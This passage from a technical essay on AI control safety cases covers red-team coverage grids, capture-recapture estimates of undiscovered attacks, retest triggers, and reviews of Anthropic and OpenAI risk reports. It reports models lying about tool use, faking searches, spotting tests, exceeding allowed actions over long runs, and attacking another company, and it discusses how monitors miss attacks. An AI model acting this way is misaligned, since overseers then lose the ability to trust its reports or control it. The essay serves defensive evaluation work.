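| Data migration and backup | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Empty: cannot change permissions |
| Access management | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Empty: no write access | 2 of 100 |

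An empty cell needs a justification that a reviewer can check, preferably against the access controls. "Read access only" is acceptable if the records confirm it. The justification for access management is weaker than it looks, because an agent that can change permissions may not be limited to those it starts with. "Not tested" is not a justification, and the developer should assume that attacks in that cell succeed until it has tested them or removed the opportunity.

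Even many clean results in a cell can be weak evidence if the test tasks don't allow the harm that is possible in deployment. For example, if the test tasks for data analysis use a database of a hundred invented customers, while the real tasks give access to every customer's records, 100 failed attempts show very little about whether real data could leave the company. For each cell, the developer should confirm that the harmful goal was achievable with the safeguards off. It should also look for harms that require steps in two classes, which have no cell of their own and need a separate row.

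The grid shows that the evidence is weaker than it first appears. The 100 clean attempts on code changes bound the average success rate over the four harms at 3%, but they bound the rate in each cell only at 11%. The bound for each cell matters because a hostile agent would pick the harm it was best at. All ten classes together would have 40 cells. If 12 were empty for good reasons, bounding the rate in each of the other 28 at 1% would take 8,400 clean attempts, nearly three times the 3,000 the company can run.

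A developer can reduce the number of attempts needed by letting the attack policy choose its own harmful goal on each task, as a real attacker would. Then 300 attempts without a success bound the success rate across the whole class at 1%, whichever harms the policy pursues. But the policy may choose badly. If it always attempts the same harm, the tests will include few attempts at the others, so the developer should still report how many times the policy attempted each harm.

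### Estimating what two teams missed

A developer can use two independent red teams to estimate how many types of attack neither has found. The method, called capture-recapture, comes from biologists who estimate animal populations by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting the marked ones in a second catch.

If team A finds 12 types of attack, team B finds 10, and 6 types are on both lists, they have found 16 between them. Team B found 6 of team A's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all types. Its 10 would then be half of a total of 20:

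$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{n_{AB}} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

So about four types remain unseen. The derivation assumes that each team is as likely to find one type as another, and that the two teams find types independently. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate is rough. If there were 35 types in all, with 19 unseen, two teams finding 12 and 10 would still share six or more about one time in twenty.

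Shared methods make the estimate too low. Two teams that use the same tools, read the same research and start from the same attacking model tend to find the same types of attack. The more their lists overlap, the fewer undiscovered types the formula predicts. If their shared methods can find 20 types but can't find another 15, the estimated total will be about 20 instead of 35.

The same error occurs if some types are easier to find than others, even when the teams never communicate. If each team has a 90% chance of finding each of ten easy types and a 10% chance of finding each of thirty hard ones, then on average each team finds 12 types and the two teams share 8.4. The formula gives a total of about 17, with fewer than two unseen, when about 24 of the 40 are unseen. If the teams instead divide the work between them, their lists will overlap less and the estimate will be too high.

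The estimate also depends on what counts as the same type. If a stricter reviewer decided that only four of the six shared types matched, the estimated total would rise to 30 and the number of unseen types would rise from 4 to 12.

In software engineering, researchers introduced this method for inspections in 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after several people have read the same document, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. The estimate helps a project decide whether to stop inspecting, as *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* explains. But *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low, which is a serious problem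 for an estimate from two red teams.

There seem to be no published two-team estimates for AI red-teaming. The most similar method is Li and colleagues' way of bounding the chance of a new kind of failure, which needed about 3,000 coding sessions on average to bring that bound below 10%. Their method builds on Good–Turing estimation, which *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) describes as a way to estimate the total probability of everything not seen in a sample. In its simplest form, the estimate is the share of observations whose type appeared only once. If a red team records 60 successful attacks, and six of them are of types that appeared only once, the chance that the next success will be of a new type is about 10%.

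That calculation assumes that the observations come from a fixed process, but red teams change their approach as they learn. *STADS* (2018) studies this problem in fuzzing, where a program tests software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. In fuzzing, the chance of a new discovery was a useful indicator of the remaining risk. However, adapting the search biased the estimates, especially early in the campaign, and the bias shrank as discoveries slowed. A red team has far fewer attempts than a fuzzer, so it may never get past the early stage.

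Outside testers can reduce the overlap in methods. In March 2026, a tester from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several weaknesses that the company had not found. METR (2026) judged that none of them severely undermined the major claims of Anthropic's risk report. METR's *Updates* reports a similar result from an exercise at OpenAI in October. A developer could learn more from such an exercise by recording how many of its own team's findings the outside tester also made.

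The two-team estimate is best used as a warning that the search for attacks is incomplete. If one team finds 12 attack types and the other finds 10, but they have only two in common, the estimate is about 60 types in all, so the search has clearly not finished. If they have nine in common, the search may be nearly finished, or the teams may be so alike that they found the same attacks. The estimate also doesn't measure how effective the unseen attacks are, which matters because a hostile model could succeed with just one effective attack.

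### When to stop, and what a repair proves

In Balesni and colleagues' procedure, rounds of attack and repair continue until the red team has no more proposals that the judge accepts. This stopping rule doesn't distinguish between a red team that runs out of proposals because the safeguards are good and one that runs out because it is tired or has used up its budget.

It is also unclear what to conclude if the red team wins once, then loses every round after the defenders repair the safeguards. Anthropic raised this question in its 2024 sketch, for a game in which the red team builds misaligned models and the defenders try to catch them. The developer shouldn't disregard the win after fixing the weakness, because its earlier confidence was mistaken and whatever led it to miss that weakness may have led it to miss others.

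Repeated rounds can also overfit the safeguards to one red team's habits. A monitor tuned until it catches 99% of attacks of known types might still catch only 70% of attacks of new types, so rerunning the known attacks would understate how many new ones get through. Anthropic's sketch warns that this overfitting can happen even if the defenders never learn how the red team built its models, because they still find out which of their changes made them win.

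Balesni and colleagues suggest limiting what the defenders know about successful attacks, so that they have to look for more general repairs. This makes each repair harder, since the defenders may not know exactly what went wrong. But there is some evidence that detailed knowledge also helps against attacks it doesn't describe. When Olmo and colleagues told monitors about known attack strategies, the monitors caught more attacks they hadn't seen before. Strategies from the same environments helped more than strategies from a separate test setting. A repair may therefore generalise within a task class, but the developer shouldn't assume it generalises across classes.

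The usual remedy for overfitting is a held-out test. The developer can set aside a second red team that takes no part in the repairs and use its attack policies only for the final check. If one of them succeeds, the developer has to repair the safeguards and find another team for the next check, because the defenders have now seen the second team's attacks.

A stopping rule might require two consecutive clean rounds, each by a fresh team. If the safeguards are so flawed that every repair leaves another serious weakness, and each team has a 60% chance of finding it, the safeguards have a 16% chance of passing in the first two rounds. If the developer may repair them and start again after each failure, their chance of passing before the third failure is 41%. With no limit on repairs, they are certain to pass eventually.

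The developer can fix this by requiring more clean rounds after each failure. If it requires two at first, three after the first failure, four after the second, and so on, the same safeguards have only about a 25% chance of ever passing, however many times the developer tries. That is still high, and it would be higher if the teams shared methods. But each repair must also pass more clean rounds than the last, so after a few failures the developer will probably prefer to withhold the task class or remove the permission that the attacks rely on.

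### When the model is more capable than its red team

All of this evidence is weaker if the deployed model is more capable than anyone or anything on the red team. Balesni and colleagues think it unclear whether a red team could be stronger than a sufficiently capable model. Redwood Research expects that the robustness of the safeguards will be very uncertain once AI systems match top human talent and run much faster than people.

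Extrapolating from red-team results may work because attack success seems to follow capability fairly smoothly. Panfilov and colleagues tested jailbreaks on more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam for language models. For a given target, they could predict success from the gap between the two models' scores. A curve fitted to one family of targets also predicted results for some newer models outside that family. A developer might therefore test attackers of increasing capability, fit a curve, and extend it to the deployed model's capability level.

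A small example shows how imprecise that can be. A red team has three attackers, each one step more capable than the last, and runs 400 attempts with each. The attackers succeed 2, 4 and 8 times (0.5%, 1% and 2%). The deployed model is two steps more capable than the strongest attacker. Extending a straight line on a log-odds scale, as Panfilov and colleagues do, predicts a success rate of 7.6%, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 36%. Ten times as many attempts would narrow the interval to between 4% and 13%, provided the trend remains linear on that scale.

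The trend may not stay linear. A more capable model could gain a skill that enables a type of attack none of the weaker models could attempt, and evaluators could not foresee this from the weaker models' results. It is also hard to know which measure of capability to extrapolate from. Panfilov and colleagues found that scores on social science questions predicted success better than scores on science and technology, which makes sense for persuading a chatbot but probably not for changing cloud settings. Four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their general capability suggested. Jailbreaking is also a different task from getting past monitoring and access limits, so the smooth trend may not carry over.

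In the same study, attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. In a control evaluation, the red team faces safeguards that include AI monitors. If a company upgrades its monitors but keeps the same red team, the attack success rate may therefore fall even if the deployed model has improved just as much as the monitors. The company could then wrongly conclude that the deployment has become safer.

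Using the deployed model as the attack policy would close the capability gap. The developer would then have to show that the model isn't sandbagging, which is a difficult but more specific problem. The developer could instead reduce what a more capable model can achieve. Redwood Research emphasizes limiting communication between AI systems and dividing up their work, so that each has little time and information for planning.

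Extrapolation seems reasonable over a small step if the developer has checked that the same method would have predicted the performance of its current strongest attacker from that of weaker ones. This check takes little work because the developer already has the older models. For a model much more capable than the attackers used to red-team it, a fitted curve isn't enough to support a ceiling of 1% in a high-stakes class, and the developer should keep that class away from the agent until it has a stronger attacker to test with.

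## Checking the tests against the deployment, before and after release

A developer can finish every step of the argument so far before the agent does any real work, so the resulting claim about the deployment may be wrong in ways that nobody on the red team thought of. To check the claim, the developer has to turn it into predictions and compare them with measurements. The transfer error is the difference between what a test predicted and what someone later measures in the deployment or in a stand-in for it.

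### Predictions that can fail

The developer can't measure the attack success rate on live systems, but it can measure the rate in a stand-in, such as a closed copy of its own systems loaded with real tasks that the red team hasn't seen. Olmo and colleagues predicted how well safeguards would hold in a test environment that represented the deployment. Their predictions were off by 3.6 percentage points when they simulated the deployment's own tasks and by 10.1 points when they relied on a separate test setting.

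The developer can also predict things that the coverage claim depends on and that it can observe in the live deployment. For access management, the company in the running example might write down three predictions before release:

- The monitor will flag about 0.5% of harmless tasks, and no more than 1%.
- A person will approve or refuse each change within four hours.
- The monitor and the reviewers together will catch at least 90 of every 100 staged attacks.

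A staged attack here is a record of real work that the red team has edited to include one of its attacks. The record goes through the ordinary monitor and review queue, but nothing in it runs on a live system. This check comes closest to measuring what the developer cares about, because it tests the live safeguards against attacks. However, it covers only attacks the red team already knows, and the developer has to make sure that a reviewer who catches one doesn't set off a real emergency response.

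The company should decide in advance how it will measure each quantity, which tasks count, and what it will do if a prediction fails. Otherwise, someone who sees a flag rate of 3%, higher than predicted, may decide that the extra flags came from unusual tasks and don't count. A very low rate can also be a sign of a problem. If the monitor flags only 0.05% of real tasks, the real tasks may be simpler than the test tasks, or the monitor may have stopped receiving part of the logs.

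### Forecasts from real conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) seems to be the most thorough published attempt to make and check predictions of this kind. The researchers forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. The new model then wrote the next reply. A grading model labelled each reply for various kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with a given label became the forecast for that behaviour. After the release, the researchers applied the same graders to real traffic.

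The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 of them come from GPT-5.4, for which the researchers tracked 20 categories, from hateful content to lying about tool use.

They filed their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. They report the new forecasts, which they filed after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

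The researchers still made mistakes under this procedure. After seeing the outcomes, they found that they had registered one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 replies when it was 267.7, an error that favoured the simulation. They also found and corrected a calculation that had made a rival method look worse than it was, so they do not treat the final comparison with that method as confirmatory. A developer that registers predictions for a safety case should also freeze the baseline figures and the code, and have someone else rerun the calculation.

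The rival method was OpenAI's usual test, which uses hard prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where no model gave a bad reply, so the test predicted no direction.

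Only four of the 13 cases come from GPT-5.4, the one release with blind forecasts. The simulation was right in all four and the hard prompts in two. Across all 27 comparisons, including those where the rate hardly changed, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

Across 60 pairs of category and release, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. The correlation is weaker evidence of accurate forecasting than it looks, because some behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others and mostly stay that way from one release to the next. A calculation from the published GPT-5.4 figures gives a correlation with the real rates of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing the previous model's rates.

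The formal test gave a similar result. On the score the researchers registered, the simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average. This score gives most weight to common behaviours, so a few categories decided the outcome.

| Behaviour (per 100,000 replies) | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
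| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation very accurately predicted the rate of lying about tools, which had tripled since the previous model. It did badly on fabricated facts, where the previous model's rate would have been a good estimate. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, was 21 times as common as the simulation predicted, but only about three times as common as in the previous model.

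The simulation came closer to the new rate than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it had changed less. So the method helps most when rates change, which is also when a better estimate matters most to a safety case. But the developer doesn't know before release which behaviours will change, and a 21-fold error would be enough to invalidate most arguments about a rare event.

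The researchers also searched the simulated replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. This search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. That is encouraging, but it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

### Unrepresentative openings or an unfaithful environment

A forecast like this can be wrong because the openings may not resemble the conversations users will have with the new model, or because the simulated environment may not work like the real one. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error after release. They first ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on openings from its own deployment. The model and the kind of openings then matched real use, so any remaining difference from the real rate came from the environment. They found the effect of the openings by comparing two simulations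 of GPT-5.4, one with openings from its own deployment and one with openings from its predecessor's.

The largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. The two errors sometimes went in opposite directions and partly cancelled, so a small total error doesn't show that both are small.

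The company in the running example can split its own transfer error in the same way, using the monitor's flag rate on harmless tasks. After release, it takes real access management tasks and reruns them in the test environment. Then

$$\frac{\text{real tasks, deployment}}{\text{test tasks, test environment}} = \frac{\text{real tasks, test environment}}{\text{test tasks, test environment}} \times \frac{\text{real tasks, deployment}}{\text{real tasks, test environment}}$$

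If the flag rate is 0.5% on the test tasks, 0.8% on real tasks in the test environment and 3% in the deployment, the choice of tasks contributes a factor of 1.6 to the sixfold error and the environment contributes a factor of 3.75. A red team that only collected better tasks would leave most of the error in place.

Building a faithful environment is harder for agents than for chat because tool outputs depend on files and services outside the conversation. For about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time when the imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.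 Guessing would give 50%.

OpenAI has since used the method for actual releases. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal coding tasks, in which a monitor flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for the new model and 73 times for its predecessor. The judge picked the simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time. OpenAI warns that these results don't directly measure the safety of external use. The results also cover only tasks whose conversation and files OpenAI could reconstruct. Tasks that depend heavily on live systems are probably the hardest to reconstruct, and they are often the dangerous ones in a control case.

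The choice of openings still affects accuracy. When Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with openings from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. The forecasts identified the better of two models 64% of the time, so an outside reviewer with no access to a company's records can learn something from public data, at least about chat.

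Recent data also seemed better than old data. For a typical category, the rate varied more during one model's life than between successive models, although OpenAI's changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of that. A company that checks its predictions only once, in the first week, could easily do so at an unrepresentative time.

### Why these forecasts say little about a hostile model

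The study measured how models ordinarily behave, not what one could achieve if it tried to cause harm.

The main study's traffic was also very different from the work in the running example. The study excluded enterprise customers, coding work, conversations with attached files, and use through the API (the interface for other companies' software). Each forecast covered one reply, whereas an agent diagnosing an incident may act for two hours.

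The method can also miss rare behaviours. OpenAI puts its limit at about one occurrence in 200,000 messages. The researchers could notice a new kind of misbehaviour in real traffic only if it occurred at least about once in 35,000 replies, even assuming their search found every kind with ten or more examples. With that threshold, a new kind of harmful action could occur 28 times in the company's million tasks and still be too rare to detect reliably.

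Finally, a hostile model might notice that it is in a simulation and behave well. In the simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. As with honeypots, this makes any forecast of what the model will choose to do less reliable.

Still, a developer can use simulation for the parts of a control case that don't involve attacks. Before switching to a new model, the developer could rerun last month's tasks with it in a closed environment and count how often the monitor flags the model's harmless work. If the new model triples the false alarms, the developer will know before its reviewers fall behind.

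### A model that worked for longer than its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that an internal model took actions beyond what it was allowed to do, and that the company's existing pre-release evaluations hadn't captured this behavior. The model was built to work unattended for very long periods. It was more persistent than earlier models and often kept trying where they would have given up and returned to the user.

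OpenAI noticed because it had given only limited access and was monitoring the model's work. It paused access and wrote new evaluations based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that tracks whole runs and can pause them. Then it replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

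The model was working unattended for longer than the tests had covered. Longer runs gave it more chances to do what it had done in shorter runs, and they also exposed new behaviour.

The evidence for the repair is weaker than the evidence for the problem. OpenAI gives no success rates, and it notes that the replays didn't always reproduce the original behaviour, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction. If the model repeats an action in only 30% of replays, the action will be absent from all of three replays about a third of the time, even if the safeguards do nothing. A developer should count only the replays in which the model attempted the action. Tests built from incidents also cover only failures that have already happened, although OpenAI found that improving the model's results on these tests made it safer in real use too.

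The model was pursuing the tasks that users had given it, not acting out of hostility, and in at least one incident it openly described what it was doing. A monitored trial is good at exposing that kind of failure, but a model that wanted to hide could have behaved well until access was wider.

### Opening access in stages

OpenAI used a similar sequence for GPT-6 Astra. An alignment evaluation could block internal use, and OpenAI restricted the model's deployment for a period before making it more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

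For the company in the running example, a first stage that gives the agent 1% of the work would test the rare classes poorly. It would include only about 50 access management tasks, and even if the monitor's true flag rate on them were 3% instead of the predicted 0.5%, there would be a 22% chance of seeing no flags. The company needs about 400 tasks to tell the two rates apart. It would then expect 2 flags at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. If it treats six or more flags as a failed prediction, it has about a 2% chance of reaching the wrong conclusion, whichever rate is true.

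So it makes more sense to open access one class at a time, with each stage long enough to check the predictions for that class. Access management would reach 400 tasks in about two weeks at full volume. During those weeks, the agent could prepare each change and a staff member could carry it out, so the agent would need no permission to make changes. Even if the agent's preparation saved staff no time, the work would take them about 130 hours. The low-stakes classes could go first, since a failed prediction there does less damage and may reveal a monitor fault that affects all the classes.

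Stages like these check working conditions, such as false alarms, delays and the kinds of tasks people actually assign, but not the agent's intentions, because a hostile agent could wait until the last stage to act.

### Logging what falls outside the tested classes

The company needs a log of every task that used permissions no tested class includes, or that ran under different safeguards from those in the tests. The access records are the best source for this log, as they were for finding drift in incident diagnosis. The log should also include requests that the access controls refused, since a rising number of refusals means people want the agent to do work nobody has tested.

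Checking tasks by hand can't replace this. If a person classifies 300 random tasks and finds none outside the tested classes, 1% of all tasks, or 10,000 of the million, could still fall outside them. But a sample can reveal differences that the access records don't show, such as requests that have become longer or vaguer.

### Numerical triggers for retesting

A company that doesn't set numerical triggers in advance will tend to explain away each small change. The triggers below follow from the earlier test results, assuming the plan with 100 clean random tests in each low-stakes class and 300 in each high-stakes class. They also assume that the company promises in its safety case an average attack success rate of at most 1%, and that staged attacks got past the safeguards 5% of the time before release.

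| What the company measures | Expected | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on harmless access management tasks | 4 a month | 10 in a month |
| Staged attacks that nobody catches | 5 in 100 | 10 in 100 |
| Code changes as a share of all tasks | 30% | 33% |
| Low-stakes tasks outside the tested classes | None | 38 in a week |
| High-stakes permission used outside its tested class | None | 1 |
| Time without a human in incident diagnosis | Up to 2 hours | Any longer run |

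The company expects about 830 access management tasks a month, so a flag rate of 0.5% would produce about four flags a month. At that rate, ten or more flags would occur by chance in about 1% of months. If the true rate rose to 3%, the trigger would almost certainly go off in the first month. If the rate doubled to 1%, the chance of the trigger going off would be about one in three each month, or roughly 70% over three months.

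Staged attacks show more clearly whether the safeguards have weakened. If the trigger is ten or more misses in 100 staged attacks, safeguards that still miss 5% will set it off about 3% of the time. If reviewers have grown careless and the safeguards now miss 20%, the trigger is nearly certain to go off.

The trigger for code changes comes from the formula for a shifted mix of tasks. Code changes had 100 clean tests and make up 30% of the work, so the bound on the average is 0.9%. It reaches 1% when they make up a third of the work. If they grew to 40%, another 20 clean tests would bring the bound back to 1%. Growth in a high-stakes class has little effect on this bound, because those classes had three times as many tests and make up much less of the work.

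The developer has to assume that every attack in untested work succeeds, so that work counts in full. The gap between 0.9% and 1% therefore leaves room for 1,000 untested tasks in six months, or about 38 a week. Both triggers draw on this gap, so if code changes have already used it up, there is no room for untested tasks. None of this protects against an agent that waits for its opportunity, so a single use of a high-stakes permission outside its tested class should be enough to act as a trigger.

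False alarms will happen, but they are tolerable if the company responds proportionately. If each of the ten classes has a monthly trigger with a 1% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in six months is 45%. When a trigger fires, the company can withdraw the permissions for the affected class, find out whether the tasks or the environment have changed, and rerun the random tests for that class. A company that expects several retests should divide its error allowance among them in advance, as it would for repeated runs before release.

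A serious incident calls for a wider halt. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened isolation, monitoring and alignment training.

### What a new model, tool or longer run invalidates

The company usually knows about some changes in advance, so it doesn't need to wait for a measurement to trigger a retest.

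| Change | What no longer holds | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The argument that the attack policies are at least as strong as the agent; the expected flag rates | Attack policies and random tests in every class; a rerun of recent tasks to forecast false alarms |
| New tool or permission | Empty cells in the grid of task classes and harms; the combined permissions of agents that communicate | Tests in every class that can reach the tool |
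| Longer runs | Attack success rates from shorter runs | Tests at the new length |
| New monitor or review process | Every attack success rate under the old safeguards | Random tests in every class those safeguards protect |

A new model requires more work than any other change because it affects every class. The test tasks and the deployment description remain usable, but the old attack policies may be too weak to represent the new agent. This also applies to an updated version of the same model, so a company that buys its model from a supplier should make sure the supplier can't replace it without notice.

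New tools are easy to underestimate because the tasks can look the same as before. Data analysis had an empty cell for corrupted records because the agent could only read the records. If someone adds a tool that writes corrections back to the database, that cell needs tests. Williams and colleagues similarly warn that their own forecasts are not evidence of robustness to sudden changes in what a model can use.

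For longer runs, the company can calculate the lowest attack success rate it should expect. If an attack succeeds in 1% of two-hour runs, and an eight-hour run is like four of those in a row, the attack will succeed in about 3.9% of eight-hour runs. This assumes that extra time gives the agent only more chances of the same kind, and OpenAI's long-running model is evidence against that.

### What a record without incidents shows

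After six months and a million tasks without an incident, someone is likely to propose fewer tests or wider permissions. For ordinary mistakes, the record is good evidence. For a hostile agent, it depends on how the agent would have behaved:

$$\text{odds of hostility after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{no incident} \mid \text{hostile})}{P(\text{no incident} \mid \text{not hostile})}$$

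A reviewer might start with an 80% credence that the agent is harmless, 10% that it is hostile and impatient, and 10% that it is hostile and patient. An impatient agent would attack on one task in 10,000, or 100 times in a million tasks. If the safeguards catch most attempts, a clean record practically rules this agent out. A patient agent would do nothing for the whole six months, so its record would certainly be clean. After seeing a clean record, the reviewer should have an 89% credence that the agent is harmless and 11% that it is hostile and patient. The total probability of hostility has nearly halved, but the probability of a patient attacker has risen slightly, and another six clean months would not lower it.

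The company also can't be sure that a clean record means no attacks, because some may have gone unnoticed. If the safeguards catch only half of all attempts, an agent that has attacked once will have a clean record half the time.

Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a note to its system card that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The problem is worse in a control case, because a clean record is evidence about P(misaligned), which the case has already set to 1. It provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards would hold. Staged attacks do provide some, because they test the safeguards even when the agent does nothing suspicious. If reviewers and the monitor catch all 100 staged attacks in a month, the company can say with 95% confidence that they miss at most 3% of attacks of that kind.

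## What developers, reviewers and regulators should ask for

A developer that follows all these steps will have a lot of evidence, nearly all of which it produced itself. A release committee, an outside reviewer, a customer or a regulator then has to decide whether that evidence is good enough. The closest published precedents for that decision seem to be Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them.

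### Anthropic's pilot report and when it stops applying

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk, the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report was practice for a requirement that the company's safety policy would impose once its models became more capable. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain that they avoided the term "safety case" because it might imply they had shown the risk to be below a level fixed in advance. They set out to describe the risk instead, so reviewers have no set limit against which to test their conclusion.

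Anthropic (2025) concluded that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was "very low but not negligible". It based this on the model's unreliability on long tasks, an audit that had found no consistent dangerous goals, and monitoring and security that limited what the model could do. A control case would have assumed that the model had dangerous goals and relied on the safeguards alone. Anthropic acknowledged that weakening any of the three could raise the risk substantially.

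Anthropic's comparison of its earlier models across stages of release is the part most like a coverage claim. Anthropic reported that these models had not changed in major, safety-relevant ways between internal testing, internal use and use by customers, and that problems found in deployment had generally shown up in testing first. This is a reasonable check on whether test results for ordinary faults carry over to deployment. It doesn't show whether safeguards that held in a test would hold in deployment, because as far as anyone knows those models weren't attacking the safeguards.

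The pilot report is most useful as a model for expiry conditions. Anthropic listed 13 assumptions behind its conclusion and gave an example of what would undermine each. Several of the examples are specific enough to check:

- Anthropic deploys a newly fine-tuned model for broad use without repeating at least part of the audit.
- A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests.
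- Fewer than 25 technical staff can see what a new model is doing in a setting where sabotage is possible.
- A new model goes through at least five times as much reinforcement learning as the last one the report covered.

Under these conditions, the report covered Claude Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released before the report came out. Only four of the 13 assumptions are about where and how people use the model, and giving it a new tool or permission wouldn't by itself breach any of them. That may be acceptable in a report that relies on the model's limited abilities, but it would be a serious gap in a control case.

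### What METR accepted and what it doubted

METR spent about ten weeks on its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). It had Anthropic's unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, samples of data from the alignment tests, and written answers to its questions. METR agrees that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, and expects the same of other models that meet the conditions in Anthropic's report.

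METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm or deny. One was that training had not penalised the model for expressing misaligned thoughts in its written reasoning. If it had, the absence of such thoughts would be weaker evidence that the model was aligned. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. A reviewer who had read only the finished report could not have discovered this.

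METR thought one of the report's three main claims was too vague, Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks. It suggested stating the complexity in terms of task length, which would let someone refute the claim. METR also could not see how Anthropic had judged the difficulty of the actions required for two of the routes to harm, sabotaging safety research and poisoning training data. That difficulty depends on the precautions in place, so the report's description of the deployment was incomplete.

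In its review, METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computation had gone into each model. It had planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, but completed only one interview before publishing. That employee's account was consistent with the answers.

The next review was quicker and more critical. Anthropic shared its report on Claude Opus 4.6 on 11 February 2026, and METR returned a draft review two weeks later after asking more than two dozen questions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, METR again accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it marked as "Uncertain" one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment. The reviewers expected the model to be able to recognise many of the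 staged situations as artificial, and wanted evidence of how often it did so and how that changed its behaviour.

METR also found little evidence for an upper limit on what the model could do. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, but changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. Without a fuller account of the process, METR could not tell whether the follow-up had corrected honest misunderstandings or put pressure on the five.

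Several of METR's recommendations amount to asking for coverage evidence:

- an analysis of how people use AI inside Anthropic and what opportunities for sabotage that creates
- a set of assessment methods that nobody uses while improving the model, so that they remain a fair test
- red-teaming of the company's own review processes
- monitoring of close to 100% of the use of Anthropic's coding tool, up from 10%

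A monitor can catch far fewer attacks in deployment than in testing if it reads a smaller share of the activity. For example, a monitor that catches 95% of the attacks it reads will score 95% in a red-team test where it reads every action, but it will catch only 9.5% of attacks in a deployment where it reads a random 10% of sessions.

METR also objected that the new report had dropped the pilot's condition that no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. Reviewers should compare each list of expiry conditions with the previous one, because a condition can disappear without anyone arguing that it has become unnecessary.

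In its summary of the review, METR says it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new signs of capability. That record is fair evidence about the model's general abilities and everyday conduct, which Anthropic's argument depended on. But a record without incidents would add almost nothing to a control case, and it isn't available to anyone who has to approve a model before release.

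A reviewer of a coverage claim should give separate verdicts on whether the claim is probably true and whether the submission shows it, because only the second verdict shows whether the developer's method can be trusted next time. METR (2026) made this distinction when it reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI automates research and development. It agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence in the report inadequate. It would probably have disagreed based on that evidence alone, but later evidence, including its own tests, had persuaded it.

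### From single models to whole companies

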